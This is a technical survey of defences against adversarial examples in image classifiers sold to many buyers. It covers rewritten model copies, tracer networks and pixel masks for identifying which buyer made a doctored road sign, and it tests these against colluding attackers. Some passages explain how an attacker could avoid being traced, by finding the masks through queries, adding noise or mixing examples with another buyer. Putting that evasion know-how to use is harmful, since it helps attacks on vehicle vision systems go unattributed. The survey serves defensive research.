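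The averaging attack now levelled off at a success rate of about 15%, even when attackers combined forty copies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for fixed attractors and 96.3% for the unaltered model. Attacks by a single buyer also became harder. On traffic signs, HopSkipJump's success rate against the attacker's own copy fell from 96.4% to 40.2%, and its replication rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. GeoDA's replication rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%.

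The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed the averaging attack for fixed attractors. Colluders who knew about the U-shaped weight might search differently. *Adaptive Attractors* argues that an attack that avoided the attractors would circle in the middle range without reaching the boundary, but it does not test such an attack. A colluding version of the boundary attack also did worse against the new copies than against the old ones, but it could use at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB, too few to tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still rising.

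A simulation in the same paper also seems to overstate how much protection is possible. It models an attack's strength against copy $i$ as $\eta O+(1-\eta)R_i$, where $O$ is a random number common to all copies and $R_i$ is specific to copy $i$, and counts the attack as successful if its strength exceeds a threshold. In this model, the success rate would approach 100% with enough colluders, because each further copy that an example must fool makes a large $O$ more likely, and an example with a large enough $O$ fools any copy. The simulated rate only seemed to settle below 20%, a result that encouraged the search for a better rewriter.

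### Why the weights must stay sealed

All the attractor schemes build each buyer's copy by adding a removable part to a shared master copy, whereas separately trained copies have no master copy in common. A buyer who could read the weights could find the added part, delete it and recover the master copy, which Zhang, Chang and Lee call unstitching. The buyer could then attack the master copy with white-box methods, and the resulting adversarial examples would threaten all ten buyers, since every copy contains it.

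Zhang, Chang and Lee suggest merging the two parts into one network by obfuscation or distillation, and demonstrate this for a spread spectrum decoder, the weaker of the two kinds in the replication tests. Ding and colleagues assume from the start that attackers will obtain the weights. They train each new version of a model from scratch on the original images plus synthetic images unrelated to the task, so that it learns some features no earlier version had. This leaves the attacker no separate part to remove, but it brings back the need to train every version.

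Parameter rewriting takes little work because it assumes that buyers can only send images to their copies and see the outputs. If one buyer breaks into the protected hardware in a car, the differences between the copies no longer protect the other cars. Most ownership watermarks, by contrast, are meant to work against a thief who has the weights and can edit them.

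## Tracing an adversarial example with a tracer network

Giving buyers copies with different weaknesses prevents many replication attacks, but some still succeed. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers how an investigator could then find the copy the attacker used. Earlier work, such as *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), tries to identify the attack algorithm, type of model or settings behind an example, not one buyer's copy.

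As with the attractors, the method assumes that buyers have only hard-label access to their copies.

### A second network in every copy

Each copy combines a classifier $C$, the same for every buyer, with a small network $T_i$ that differs from buyer to buyer. Fang and colleagues call this second network the tracer. Both networks receive the same image $x$ and return one number per class, and the copy adds the numbers together:

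$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x)$$

The seller rescales the classifier's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The tracer's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 in the main tests. With $\alpha=0.15$, the tracer can shift the gap between two classes by at most 0.3. If the classifier gives "stop" a score of 1 and no other class more than 0.6, the tracer cannot change the answer, so the copies agree on most ordinary photographs.

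The tracer has to meet three requirements:

- It should be easier to attack than the classifier, so that an attack works mainly through the tracer.
- It should use similar image features to the classifier, so that an attack on those features also affects the tracer.
- Its classes should not overlap with the classifier's, so that changes aimed at one network do not interfere much with the other.

### Training a tracer that overreacts

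The seller trains one tracer, $T_0$, as half of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from them. $T_0$ is the encoder. For a classifier with $K$ classes it returns $K$ numbers. Half of them set the means of some random distributions and the other half set their spreads, and the decoder works from numbers drawn at random from those distributions. (Fang and colleagues do not explain how they halve the 43 numbers for German traffic signs.)

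The VAE's loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{VAE}}=\lVert V(X)-X\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,N(0,1)\big),$$

where $V(X)$ is the rebuilt version of the images $X$. The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second keeps the random distributions close to the standard normal one. This training addresses the second and third requirements. The tracer learns from the same images as the classifier, but for a different task, so none of its outputs stands for "stop" or "speed limit".

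A second loss makes the tracer easy to attack. The seller adds a random amount between 0 and 0.01 to every pixel of an image, which is at most 2.55 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and compares the tracer's outputs before and after:

$$L_{\mathrm{trap}}=\frac{T_0(x)\cdot T_0(x_\xi)}{\lVert T_0(x)\rVert\,\lVert T_0(x_\xi)\rVert}-\cos\theta,\qquad L=0.001\,L_{\mathrm{VAE}}+L_{\mathrm{trap}}$$

Here $x_\xi$ is the noisy image. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, and $\theta$ is the angle the seller wants. Fang and colleagues chose 75°, so noise that a person would hardly see should swing the tracer's output most of the way to a right angle. (As printed, the formula would give $\theta$ no influence on training, because $\cos\theta$ is a constant. They presumably penalised the distance from the target angle.)

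The angle had a large effect in a test with five copies on CIFAR-10. The method identified the source of 31.8% of adversarial examples at 15°, 80.0% at 30°, 98.0% at 75° and 95.0% at 90°. When Fang and colleagues used five random tracers without this training, accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 32.6% across six combinations of network and data set, compared with 20% for guessing among five copies. An untrained tracer probably reacts so little to small changes that the copies are nearly identical.

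### Shuffling one tracer into many

The seller makes the other tracers by reordering the outputs of $T_0$:

$$T_i(x)=\pi_i\big(T_0(x)\big)$$

The permutation $\pi_i$ differs for each buyer. In Buyer 1's copy, the tracer's first output might count towards "stop" and its second towards "speed limit", while in Buyer 2's copy the second output counts towards "stop" and the third towards "speed limit". Making a new copy therefore takes a new permutation but no training.

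Fang and colleagues allow any two permutations to agree in at most one position, which limits the number of copies to $K(K-1)$. Two copies that used the same output for "stop" and also the same output for "speed limit" would agree in two positions, so every copy must use a different ordered pair of outputs for these two classes. There are only $K(K-1)$ such pairs.

For ten classes the formula gives 90 copies, but the seller cannot make that many. Bierbrauer and Metsch show in *A Bound on Permutation Codes* that a full set exists only if there is a projective plane of order $K$, a regular arrangement of points and lines. Because no plane of order 10 exists, their results lower the limit to 87. The largest set known when they wrote had 49 copies.

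Traffic signs are easier because the German data set has 43 classes, a prime number. Bereg, Mojica and colleagues (2018) note in *Constructing Permutation Arrays using Partition and Extension* that the full number is possible whenever $K$ is a power of a prime, so the seller can make $43\times 42=1{,}806$ copies. The seller numbers the classes from 0 to 42, picks $a$ between 1 and 42 and $b$ between 0 and 42 for each buyer, and assigns class $k$ the output numbered by the remainder when $ak+b$ is divided by 43. Any two buyers' rules agree for at most one $k$.

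The seller can also get past the limit by scrambling blocks of the image in a different order for each buyer before the tracer receives it. Fang and colleagues combined scrambling with permutation in ten copies and traced between 94.9% and 98.7% of examples, about the same as with either technique alone.

### How the tracer affects the attack

The direction HopSkipJump estimates for crossing the decision boundary depends on the sum of the two networks' gradients, with the tracer's gradient multiplied by $\alpha$. If the tracer's scores change 20 times as fast as the classifier's when the image changes, then with $\alpha=0.15$ the tracer's part of the sum is three times as large as the classifier's. The estimated direction therefore mostly follows the tracer. The attacker sees only the final class, so they cannot separate the two parts.

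An attacker who wants Buyer 1's copy to read "speed limit" will therefore raise the tracer output that counts towards "speed limit" in that copy and lower the one that counts towards "stop". In other copies these two outputs count towards different classes, so the same changes do not systematically favour "speed limit" over "stop".

With $\alpha=0.15$, however, the tracer can overcome a lead of at most 0.3 for the correct class, and with $\alpha=0.05$ only 0.1. The attacker must therefore change the input enough to reduce the classifier's own lead below that limit. A larger $\alpha$ lets the tracer contribute more to the attack, which strengthens the evidence but also changes more of the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

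### The decision rule

To trace a sign, the investigator runs it through every copy and notes the wrong class, "speed limit", and the original class, "stop". For each copy she subtracts the tracer's number for the original class from its number for the wrong class:

$$d_i=T_i(x)[\text{wrong}]-T_i(x)[\text{original}]$$

The owner then names the copy with the largest $d_i$. The published method chooses the two classes with the highest scores, while in an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' paper the owner identified the original class by looking at the image. She must use the same two classes for every copy, because a copy that still classifies the sign correctly ranks them in the opposite order.

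Here is an example with invented numbers, four classes and $\alpha=0.15$. The classifier gives "stop" 1.00 and "speed limit" 0.80. $T_0$ returns −0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, and each copy shifts these outputs by one more place:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer, "speed limit" | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Tracer, "stop" | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Difference $d_i$ | 1.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Final score, "speed limit" | 0.935 | 0.830 | 0.785 |
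| Final score, "stop" | 0.880 | 1.135 | 1.030 |
| Copy's answer | speed limit | stop | stop |

Copy 1 has the largest difference, so the investigator names Buyer 1.

The rule was certain to identify the source copy here. Let $g$ be the classifier's lead for the original class, which is 0.20 in this example. A copy prefers the wrong class when $\alpha d_i$ is greater than $g$, so $d_i$ must exceed $0.20/0.15$, or about 1.33. The attack worked on the source copy, so its $d_i$ is above this level, while every copy that still prefers "stop" is at or below it. If an example fools only its source, the source therefore has the largest $d_i$, and the rule will always identify it, provided that all copies share the same classifier.

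Because the copies share a classifier, the rule also amounts to accusing the buyer whose copy the sign fools most strongly. The wrong class's final lead in copy $i$ is $\alpha d_i-g$, and $g$ is the same for all copies, so "speed limit" beats "stop" by the most in the copy with the largest $d_i$.

### Results with five copies

Fang and colleagues tested five copies at a time. For each combination of network, data set, attack and $\alpha$, they made 1,000 adversarial examples that fooled one copy and counted how often the rule identified that copy. They used four hard-label attacks. The boundary attack, HopSkipJump and QEBA all use random noise to estimate where to move next, and QEBA saves queries by searching in a simplified version of the image space. SurFree relies on the geometry of the boundary and does not estimate a gradient.

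The table gives the percentage of examples traced with $\alpha=0.05$ and then with $\alpha=0.15$. Mini-ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

| Data and network | Boundary | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 97.3, 98.0 | 95.2, 97.5 | 94.4, 98.0 | 83.3, 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 85.7, 97.8 | 87.3, 90.2 | 73.1, 92.8 | 70.0, 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 87.3, 95.7 | 87.3, 96.4 | 84.7, 96.7 | 77.8, 94.7 |
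| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 89.3, 95.6 | 88.9, 95.2 | 81.0, 95.6 | 81.4, 94.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 89.9, 94.5 | 89.4, 94.2 | 89.0, 96.4 | 85.1, 93.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet, VGG19 | 80.6, 93.4 | 81.7, 90.7 | 80.6, 92.7 | 85.7, 93.3 |

Even the lowest result, 70.0%, is far above the 20% expected from guessing. The larger $\alpha$ improved every result, and the results for SurFree improved the most on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. Fang and colleagues suggest that SurFree may miss a tracer with a small weight because the attack does not follow a gradient. They attribute the weaker VGG results to the classifier, which may be easier to attack directly than ResNet.

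Adding the tracer reduced accuracy slightly. With $\alpha=0.15$, the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 scored 94.07% on ordinary images, compared with 94.30% without a tracer. The largest drop was on traffic signs, where VGG16 fell from 97.59% to 96.84%. This drop of 0.75 percentage points means about 31% more misread signs. At $\alpha=0.2$ the same network fell to 95.52%, and the main tests use no value above 0.15.

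None of these tests used a physical sign. A photograph of a sign differs from the attacker's computed image by much more than the faint noise that shifts the tracer's output by 75°, so the tracer's scores on the photograph may bear little relation to its scores on the original pattern. A pattern that depends on the tracer's reaction to tiny changes is also unlikely to work through a car's camera. A pattern that still works despite changes in light, angle and blur probably acts mainly on the shared classifier, which would leave the investigator with less evidence. The method may therefore work better for attacks sent as digital files than for stickers on a stop sign.

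### The examples that harm other buyers

The overall figures combine examples that fool only the attacker's copy with examples that also fool somebody else's. Only a transferable example can cause the incident that starts an investigation. Fang and colleagues report the two groups separately for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 examples in each row:

| Attack | $\alpha$ | Fooled only the source | Traced | Transferable | Traced |
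|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 314 | 314 | 686 | 638 (93.0%) |
| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 746 | 746 | 254 | 229 (90.2%) |
| HopSkipJump | 0.15 | 892 | 892 | 108 | 81 (75.0%) |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 692 | 692 | 308 | 252 (81.8%) |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 682 | 682 | 318 | 289 (90.9%) |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 658 | 658 | 342 | 322 (94.2%) |

The rule traced all 3,984 examples that fooled only their source, but a shared classifier mathematically guarantees that result. Only the other 2,016 examples test the rule, and it traced 1,811 of them, or 90%. In the worst setting, 27 of the 108 harmful examples would have led to a false accusation, although overall accuracy was above 97%.

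Against HopSkipJump, a stronger tracer cut the share of adversarial examples that fooled another copy from 68.6% to 10.8%, but those that still transferred were harder to trace. Against QEBA, about a third of the examples transferred at every setting, but the rule traced more of them as $\alpha$ rose.

Fang and colleagues describe tracing as a fail-safe for when prevention fails. The results support this, but an attacker could exploit the rule. Suppose the classifier's lead for "stop" is only 0.03 and the differences $d_i$ for three copies are 1.7, 0.5 and −0.3. With $\alpha=0.15$, "speed limit" leads by 0.225 in Copy 1 and by 0.045 in Copy 2, and trails by 0.075 in Copy 3. The rule identifies Buyer 1 as the attacker. If Buyer 2 made the sign and stopped soon after crossing the boundary of Copy 2, Buyer 1 is a victim who has been wrongly accused.

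A buyer could do this deliberately by repeatedly halving the last step until the sign only just fools their own copy. Any other copy that also classifies it as "speed limit" would then probably have a larger lead and outscore the real source. Hard-label attacks tend to finish close to the boundary anyway, so it is surprising that the rule traced so many of the transferable examples they produced. Either these examples had gone further past the source's boundary than past the others', or the other copies assigned them to a third class. Fang and colleagues do not report the leads, which would show which explanation is right.

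Fang and colleagues' earlier version, which used two copies with separately trained tracers, shows that the rule can fail badly. At $\alpha=0.15$, only seven of 1,000 HopSkipJump examples fooled both copies, and they traced none of the seven. Seven is a small sample, but random guessing between two copies would get all seven wrong less than 1% of the time. But they traced at least 97.5% of the transferable QEBA examples at every setting.

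A buyer who wants a pattern to work on real roads has a reason to go past the boundary, since a small change in the light could make a pattern at the boundary fail. That helps the investigator, but how much is unknown without physical tests.

### Why ten copies do not settle the case of thousands

More copies give an innocent buyer's tracer more chances to score highest by accident. Let $D$ be the source's score on some example, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that an innocent copy scores below $t$. With $m$ copies, the source must beat $m-1$ innocent ones. If their scores are independent, this happens with probability $F(D)^{m-1}$. $D$ varies from example to example, so the accuracy is the average

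$$\text{accuracy}(m)=E\big[F(D)^{m-1}\big].$$

Fang and colleagues estimate this average by sampling. They draw one score from the source's distribution and $m-1$ from an innocent copy's, check whether the source's score is the highest, and repeat this 1,000 times. For two to ten copies, the estimates were close to the measured results. With ten copies, tracing identified the right source of HopSkipJump examples 97.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, 95.4% on traffic signs and 94.4% on mini-ImageNet, according to the paper's supplement.

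They conclude that the same sampling can predict accuracy for a large number of copies. But the prediction depends on very rare innocent scores that a test with ten copies can hardly detect. Suppose the source beats a given innocent copy with certainty in 97.5% of examples and never in the rest. Accuracy is then 97.5% however many copies there are. Now suppose that in the first group the source beats it with probability 0.9995 instead:

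| Copies | Probability 1 | Probability 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 59% |

At ten copies, the two cases differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the typical sampling error with 1,000 examples. The published figures vary by more than that. With QEBA on CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy rose from 98.0% with five copies to 98.8% with ten, although adding innocent copies can only make tracing harder.

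The innocent copies' scores are also not independent when the seller makes the tracers by permutation, although Fang and colleagues show that they follow nearly the same distribution. For any one sign, every copy's score is a difference between two of the same $K$ outputs of $T_0$. If the seller of the sign classifier used all 1,806 permutations, each ordered pair of outputs would belong to exactly one copy. The rule would then find the source only if the attack had made one of the source's two outputs the highest of all 43 and the other the lowest. A seller with that many buyers would need to test the full set.

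### Two buyers attack together

As with the attractors, two colluders who look for a sign that fools both their copies rely more on the part the copies share. Fang and colleagues tested this with the boundary attack on CIFAR-10, and tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% for a single attacker to 50.0% for two.

The paper does not define a correct trace when there are two sources, so it is hard to judge how serious this fall is. If the rule had to name one particular colluder, 50% might mean that it always named one of the two. If naming either colluder counted as correct, the rule named an innocent buyer half the time. In that case, at least half of the examples must also have fooled a third copy, because a copy that still classifies the image correctly cannot outscore the colluders' copies.

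The proposed fix is to also give each copy its own classifier. Fang and colleagues trained six classifiers with an extra loss that pushes their gradients in different directions, and accuracy under the same attack returned to 97.5%. But the seller must then train a full classifier for every buyer, which removes the main saving of the original design. The guarantee for examples that fool only their source also no longer holds, because $g$ now differs between copies.

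*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, addresses collusion by hiding a different coded set of pixels from each of ten copies. The students mixed two buyers' finished adversarial examples and identified both buyers in 56% to 85% of transferable cases, depending on the network, data and attack. Their method needs the original image and the number of colluders, and it has not been peer reviewed.

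### A closed list of suspects

The rule always selects a buyer, because one of the copies must have the highest score. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker used one of the copies on the list. But the maker of a doctored road sign could have used a rival's classifier or a surrogate, and a sign that the cars misread because of dirt has no attacker. In each case the rule would still select one of the ten carmakers. If no copy has any special connection with the sign, each carmaker has about a one in ten chance of being accused.

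The investigator could require a minimum score before accusing anyone. Fang and colleagues do not propose this, but their comparison of score distributions indicates how well it might work. They measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The statistic for source and innocent scores was 0.925 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.807 for VGG16 on traffic signs.

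Even at the best threshold, the share of sources scoring below it and the share of innocent copies scoring above it therefore add up to 7.5% in the first case and 19.3% in the second. Suppose the 7.5% splits equally, and a sign from outside the list produces scores like those of innocent copies. Each of the ten buyers would then have a 3.75% chance of exceeding the threshold, and if their scores were independent, at least one would exceed it about 32% of the time. A higher threshold would flag fewer innocent buyers but miss more real sources.

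## Tracing an adversarial example with pixel masks

With the tracer network, an investigator identifies the source of a doctored sign by how strongly each copy responds to it. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, instead examine the alteration itself. Each buyer's copy ignores its own secret set of pixel values, so changing them does little to help an attack on that copy. If the attacker changed a stop sign almost everywhere except at the values Buyer 3's copy ignores, suspicion falls on Buyer 3. Cheng and Min (2022) presented an earlier version at a workshop under the same title.

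### A blind spot in every copy

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. By default, Cheng and colleagues' published code picks 100 of them at random for each copy, or about 3%. The copy's mask $m_j$ has a 1 for every value on this list and a 0 for the rest. The copy sets the listed values to zero before its first layer receives the image:

$$M_j(x)=f_j\big(x\odot(1-m_j)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists position by position, and $f_j$ is the network that receives the masked input. Changing a masked value has no effect on the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to that value is exactly zero, and the Fast Gradient Sign Method would leave it unchanged.

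The seller trains one base network and splits it into a head (the first few layers) and a tail (the rest). Every buyer's copy has the same tail. For each buyer, the seller adds a mask and trains only the head, starting from the base network's weights, for ten more passes over the training images so that the head learns to work without the values the mask removes. In ResNet18, the head holds about 150,000 of the network's 11 million weights.

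### What a black-box attack leaves behind

The code includes five black-box attacks. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT need only the final class, while NES, Bandit and SimBA also use the probabilities. Attackers using the last three therefore get more information from the model than those in the tracer tests, who had only hard-label access.

The mask shows more clearly with some attacks than with others. The simplest version of SimBA changes one value at a time and keeps the change only if the probability of the correct class falls. Changing a masked value never lowers that probability, so the masked values end up unchanged.

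NES leaves a fainter trace. It adds random noise to the whole image, observes how the loss reacts and moves the image in the direction that seemed to help. At a masked value, this estimate averages zero but is rarely zero in any one step, so the attack changes the value by chance. Suppose the image has $d$ values, the slope is equally steep at all the unmasked ones, and the attack takes $T$ steps with $q$ random directions in each. The deliberate part of the change to an unmasked value is then about

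$$\sqrt{\frac{qT}{d}}$$

times as large as the random part. With the code's setting of 15 directions, this ratio is only 0.07 after one step and 0.7 after 100 steps. By then, the masked values have changed about 82% as much as the others. The investigator has to detect that difference from 100 values, in an image where some regions attract more changes than others anyway.

### Tracing with the original image

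If the investigator has the original image $x$ as well as the altered image $x'$, she can subtract one from the other. The code gives each copy a score, and the copy with the lowest score is the suspect:

$$s_j=\sum_{p:\,m_{j,p}=1}|x'_p-x_p|+\alpha\,\ell_j$$

The sum measures how much the attacker changed the values that copy $j$ ignores. The second term, $\ell_j$, is the copy's loss on the altered image, measured against the correct class. It is low if the copy still gives the correct class a fairly high probability. The code's demonstration sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 and rules out every copy that still classifies the image correctly, since the attack must have worked on the copy the attacker used.

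Here is an example with invented numbers, in which three copies read a doctored stop sign as a speed limit:

| | Copy 3 | Copy 5 | Copy 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at the masked values | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Loss | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Score | 2.66 | 3.37 | 3.29 |

The investigator would name Buyer 3 because the attacker made smaller changes to the values that Copy 3 ignores than to those that the other two copies ignore, and because the attack only just fooled Copy 3.

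The loss is useful because NES and Bandit, as the code runs them, stop at the first step that fools the source copy. The image may therefore fool an innocent copy more strongly. If the alteration is small, the loss can outweigh the evidence from the mask.

The code counts an example only if it fools its source and at least one other copy, which makes the test harder and more realistic than one that includes every successful attack. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many copies each example fools. If an example fools only its source and one other copy, a random guess between the two is right half the time, even if the seller has distributed 50 copies.

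### Tracing without the original image

Often the investigator has only the altered image. The code's alternative is to run every head with every mask. Let $c_{jk}$ be the probability that head $j$ gives to its top class when it uses mask $k$. The score is

$$s_j=\frac{c_{jj}}{\sum_k c_{jk}}+\alpha\,\ell_j,$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 in the demonstration, and the lowest score again identifies the suspect. The fraction compares a head's confidence under its own mask with its total confidence under all the masks. With its own mask, the source copy is only just fooled, so it should be rather unsure. A different mask hides some of the attacker's changes and lets others through, which may move the image away from the boundary and make the head more confident. For 50 copies, the investigator needs 2,500 combinations of head and mask.

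The two terms of this score differ greatly in size. With 50 masks, the fraction is close to 1/50, or 0.02, for every copy, and it usually varies by no more than 0.01 or 0.02. With ten classes, the loss term can differ by up to 0.27 between two fooled copies, a range this narrow because the code converts the scores to probabilities twice. The investigator would therefore mostly accuse the buyer whose copy the image fools least.

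The tracer network's rule does the opposite and picks the copy that the image fools most strongly. The tracer may miss a buyer who stops the attack right at the decision boundary of their own copy, but this score finds that buyer easily. If the buyer continues until their copy is 90% sure of the wrong answer, the tracer has stronger evidence, but the mask method without the original image may then wrongly identify an innocent buyer whose copy was barely fooled.

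### A code for attackers who mix their examples

If Buyers 1 and 3 each doctor the same stop sign image and average their two versions pixel by pixel, neither mask stands out, because each buyer's attack has changed many of the values that the other's copy ignores. Only the values that both copies ignore remain almost unchanged.

Hu and colleagues built their undergraduate project, which Minhao Cheng advised, on this observation. They choose the masks so that every small group of buyers has a different set of shared blind spots. The logical AND of several masks is 1 only where all of them are 1. In a $K$-resilient AND code, no two groups of up to $K$ masks have the same AND. DeepMarks uses the same property to find colluders from the bits in a leaked network.

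The students' own three-client example breaks this definition. Its masks are 1001, 1011 and 0111, and the AND of the first two is 1001, which is also the mask of client 1 alone. The investigator could not tell whether client 2 had taken part unless she already knew how many attackers there were. The masks 0111, 1011 and 1101 satisfy the definition:

| Group | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0111 |
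| Client 2 | 1011 |
| Client 3 | 1101 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 0011 |
| Clients 1 and 3 | 0101 |
| Clients 2 and 3 | 1001 |

All six patterns differ. Suppose clients 1 and 3 attack a four-pixel image. Client 1's copy responds only to position 1, so its attack changes the four positions by 0.80, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Client 3's copy responds only to position 3, so its attack changes them by 0.02, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.02. The average of the two changes is 0.41, 0.02, 0.31 and 0.02, which leaves positions 2 and 4 nearly unchanged.

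The investigator gives each pair an innocence score, Hu and colleagues' term for the average change at the pair's shared blind spots. Clients 1 and 2 score $(0.31+0.02)/2=0.165$, clients 2 and 3 score $(0.41+0.02)/2=0.215$, and clients 1 and 3 score 0.02. The investigator identifies clients 1 and 3 as the guilty pair because their score is the lowest.

With the 100-value masks in Cheng and colleagues' code, two copies would both ignore only about three of the same values, too few for a reliable score. The students therefore set each position of every mask by a coin toss, so each copy ignores about half of the image. Two copies then both ignore about 768 of the image's 3,072 values, and three copies all ignore about 384.

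### Results with ten copies

Hu and colleagues made ten copies of each network and counted only transferable examples. With two attackers, a trace was correct only if it named both. Ten buyers form 45 possible pairs, so a random guess would succeed once in 45 attempts, or 2.2% of the time. They tested six ways of mixing two examples, such as taking the mean, the larger or the smaller of the two values for each pixel. The table gives the percentage of correct traces:

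| Data and network | Attack | One attacker | Two, mean | Two, larger value | Two, average of all six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | NES | 91.0 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | SimBA | 95.7 | 82.4 | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | NES | 94.4 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | SimBA | 96.4 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 82.9 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | NES | 94.6 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
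| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | SimBA | 97.0 | 91.5 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | NES | 91.7 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | SimBA | 97.4 | 86.6 | 72.7 | 80.2 |

These results are far better than chance, but in about 40% of the NES tests, at least one of the two accused buyers was innocent. The students point out that NES estimates its direction noisily, so it disturbs the masked values more than SimBA does.

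The averages over all six methods make tracing SimBA look somewhat easier than it is. With only two examples, the median equals the mean, and so does a third method that adds the larger and smaller values and subtracts the median. The average therefore counts the mean three times, and the mean is the easiest mixture of SimBA examples to trace.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the mean filters out noise, whereas taking the larger or smaller value keeps it. This explanation does not fit the VGG16 results for NES on CIFAR-10, where the mean was slightly harder to trace. For SimBA, the reason may be simpler. If only one attacker has changed a value, taking the larger of the two keeps the change only if that attacker raised it. About half of these changes therefore disappear, and the investigator has less to compare.

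Two buyers who mix their examples become considerably harder to identify, and their attack does not get much weaker. With SimBA, an example from a single attacker fooled about 18% of the copies on which the students tried it, and the mixtures fooled 12% to 14%. With NES, a single attacker's example fooled 17% and the mixtures about 18%.

The larger masks reduced the networks' accuracy:

| Data and network | Without masks | With masks |
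|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.0% | 80.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 97.9% | 94.3% |

In three of the four rows, the network makes at least twice as many mistakes as before, although the students write that performance stays "largely intact in most cases". VGG16 misclassifies nearly three times as many signs, an increase that a carmaker would be unlikely to accept.

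### Knowing how many attackers there were

With the students' method, assuming the wrong number of attackers leads directly to false accusations. Suppose Buyer 1 acted alone but the investigator looks for a pair. Every blind spot that Buyer 1 shares with another buyer is also one of Buyer 1's own, so all nine pairs that include Buyer 1 have low scores. The investigator will name Buyer 1 and an innocent buyer picked almost at random from the other nine.

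If the seller looks for one attacker when there were two, she finds at most one of them. She could instead try each group size and stop at the smallest group with a score near zero, but Hu and colleagues do not test this, and with noisy attacks it is unclear how close to zero a score must be. The number of groups to compare also grows quickly with group size. With 100 buyers, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

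When there are several doctored images, the students add up each group's scores over all of them, which averages out some of the noise. In their tests, accuracy rose with the number of images and fell when a third attacker joined.

They assume that attackers finish their examples separately and mix them afterwards. The AND code should also apply, at least in principle, if the attackers search against several copies at once, as in Zhang and colleagues' collusion tests. When two attackers search for an image that fools both copies, a value masked in only one copy still affects the other, so changing any value that isn't masked in both can help the search.

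### How a buyer could remove the evidence

A buyer can find the mask by experiment. If the copy returns probabilities, the buyer can change one value of an image at a time and note which changes have no effect. This takes 3,072 queries for a small image. If the copy returns only labels, the buyer can start from an image on the decision boundary, where either raising or lowering most unmasked values should change the label. Raising and lowering every value once takes 6,144 queries, fewer than the 10,000 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues thought plausible for a car.

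The buyer can then erase the evidence by adding noise to the masked values until they have changed as much as the rest of the image. The buyer's own copy ignores these values, so the attack still works on it as well as before. Two buyers who shared information could do the same with the values masked in both their copies. The students' experiments do not include an attacker who knows about the masks.

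Accidental changes are also a problem. Saving a picture in a compressed format slightly alters most of its pixel values, including the masked ones. Resizing or cropping it means the pixel positions no longer line up with the mask.

Hu and colleagues give an adversarial sticker on a road sign as a practical example, but their method would have great difficulty tracing one. The mask applies to fixed positions in the network's input image, and a given patch of the sign moves across those positions as a car approaches. The investigator would also need a photograph of the clean sign from the same angle and in the same light. In Cheng and colleagues' code, the limit for NES and Bandit allows an average change of less than five brightness levels out of 255 per value, and a passing cloud can change a photograph by more than that.

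### Masks and tracers compared

Fang and colleagues can make another tracer without further training, but each new masked copy needs its own fine-tuned head. Ten passes over the data is modest, but the students used 100, twice as many as for the original network. Each pass still takes much of the usual computation because, although only the head changes, the error signal must travel back through the whole tail to reach it. But the supply of masks is practically unlimited, unlike that of reordered tracers.

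The tracer also lowers accuracy less, by at most 0.75 percentage points in the main tests, compared with 1.7 to 10.2 points for masks that cover half the image. Smaller masks should lower accuracy less, but they leave fewer values for identifying a single attacker and almost none for identifying a pair.

If the investigator has the original image, masks provide evidence that the tracer cannot. The investigator can point to the pixels that the attacker left unchanged, and this pattern depends on how the attacker made the example, not on which copies it fools. The reported results don't show which design is better. The students' figures for one attacker, 91.0% to 97.4%, are higher than the 90% of transferable examples that the tracer identified, but the students' investigator had the original image, and the attackers used different methods and saw the copies' probabilities.

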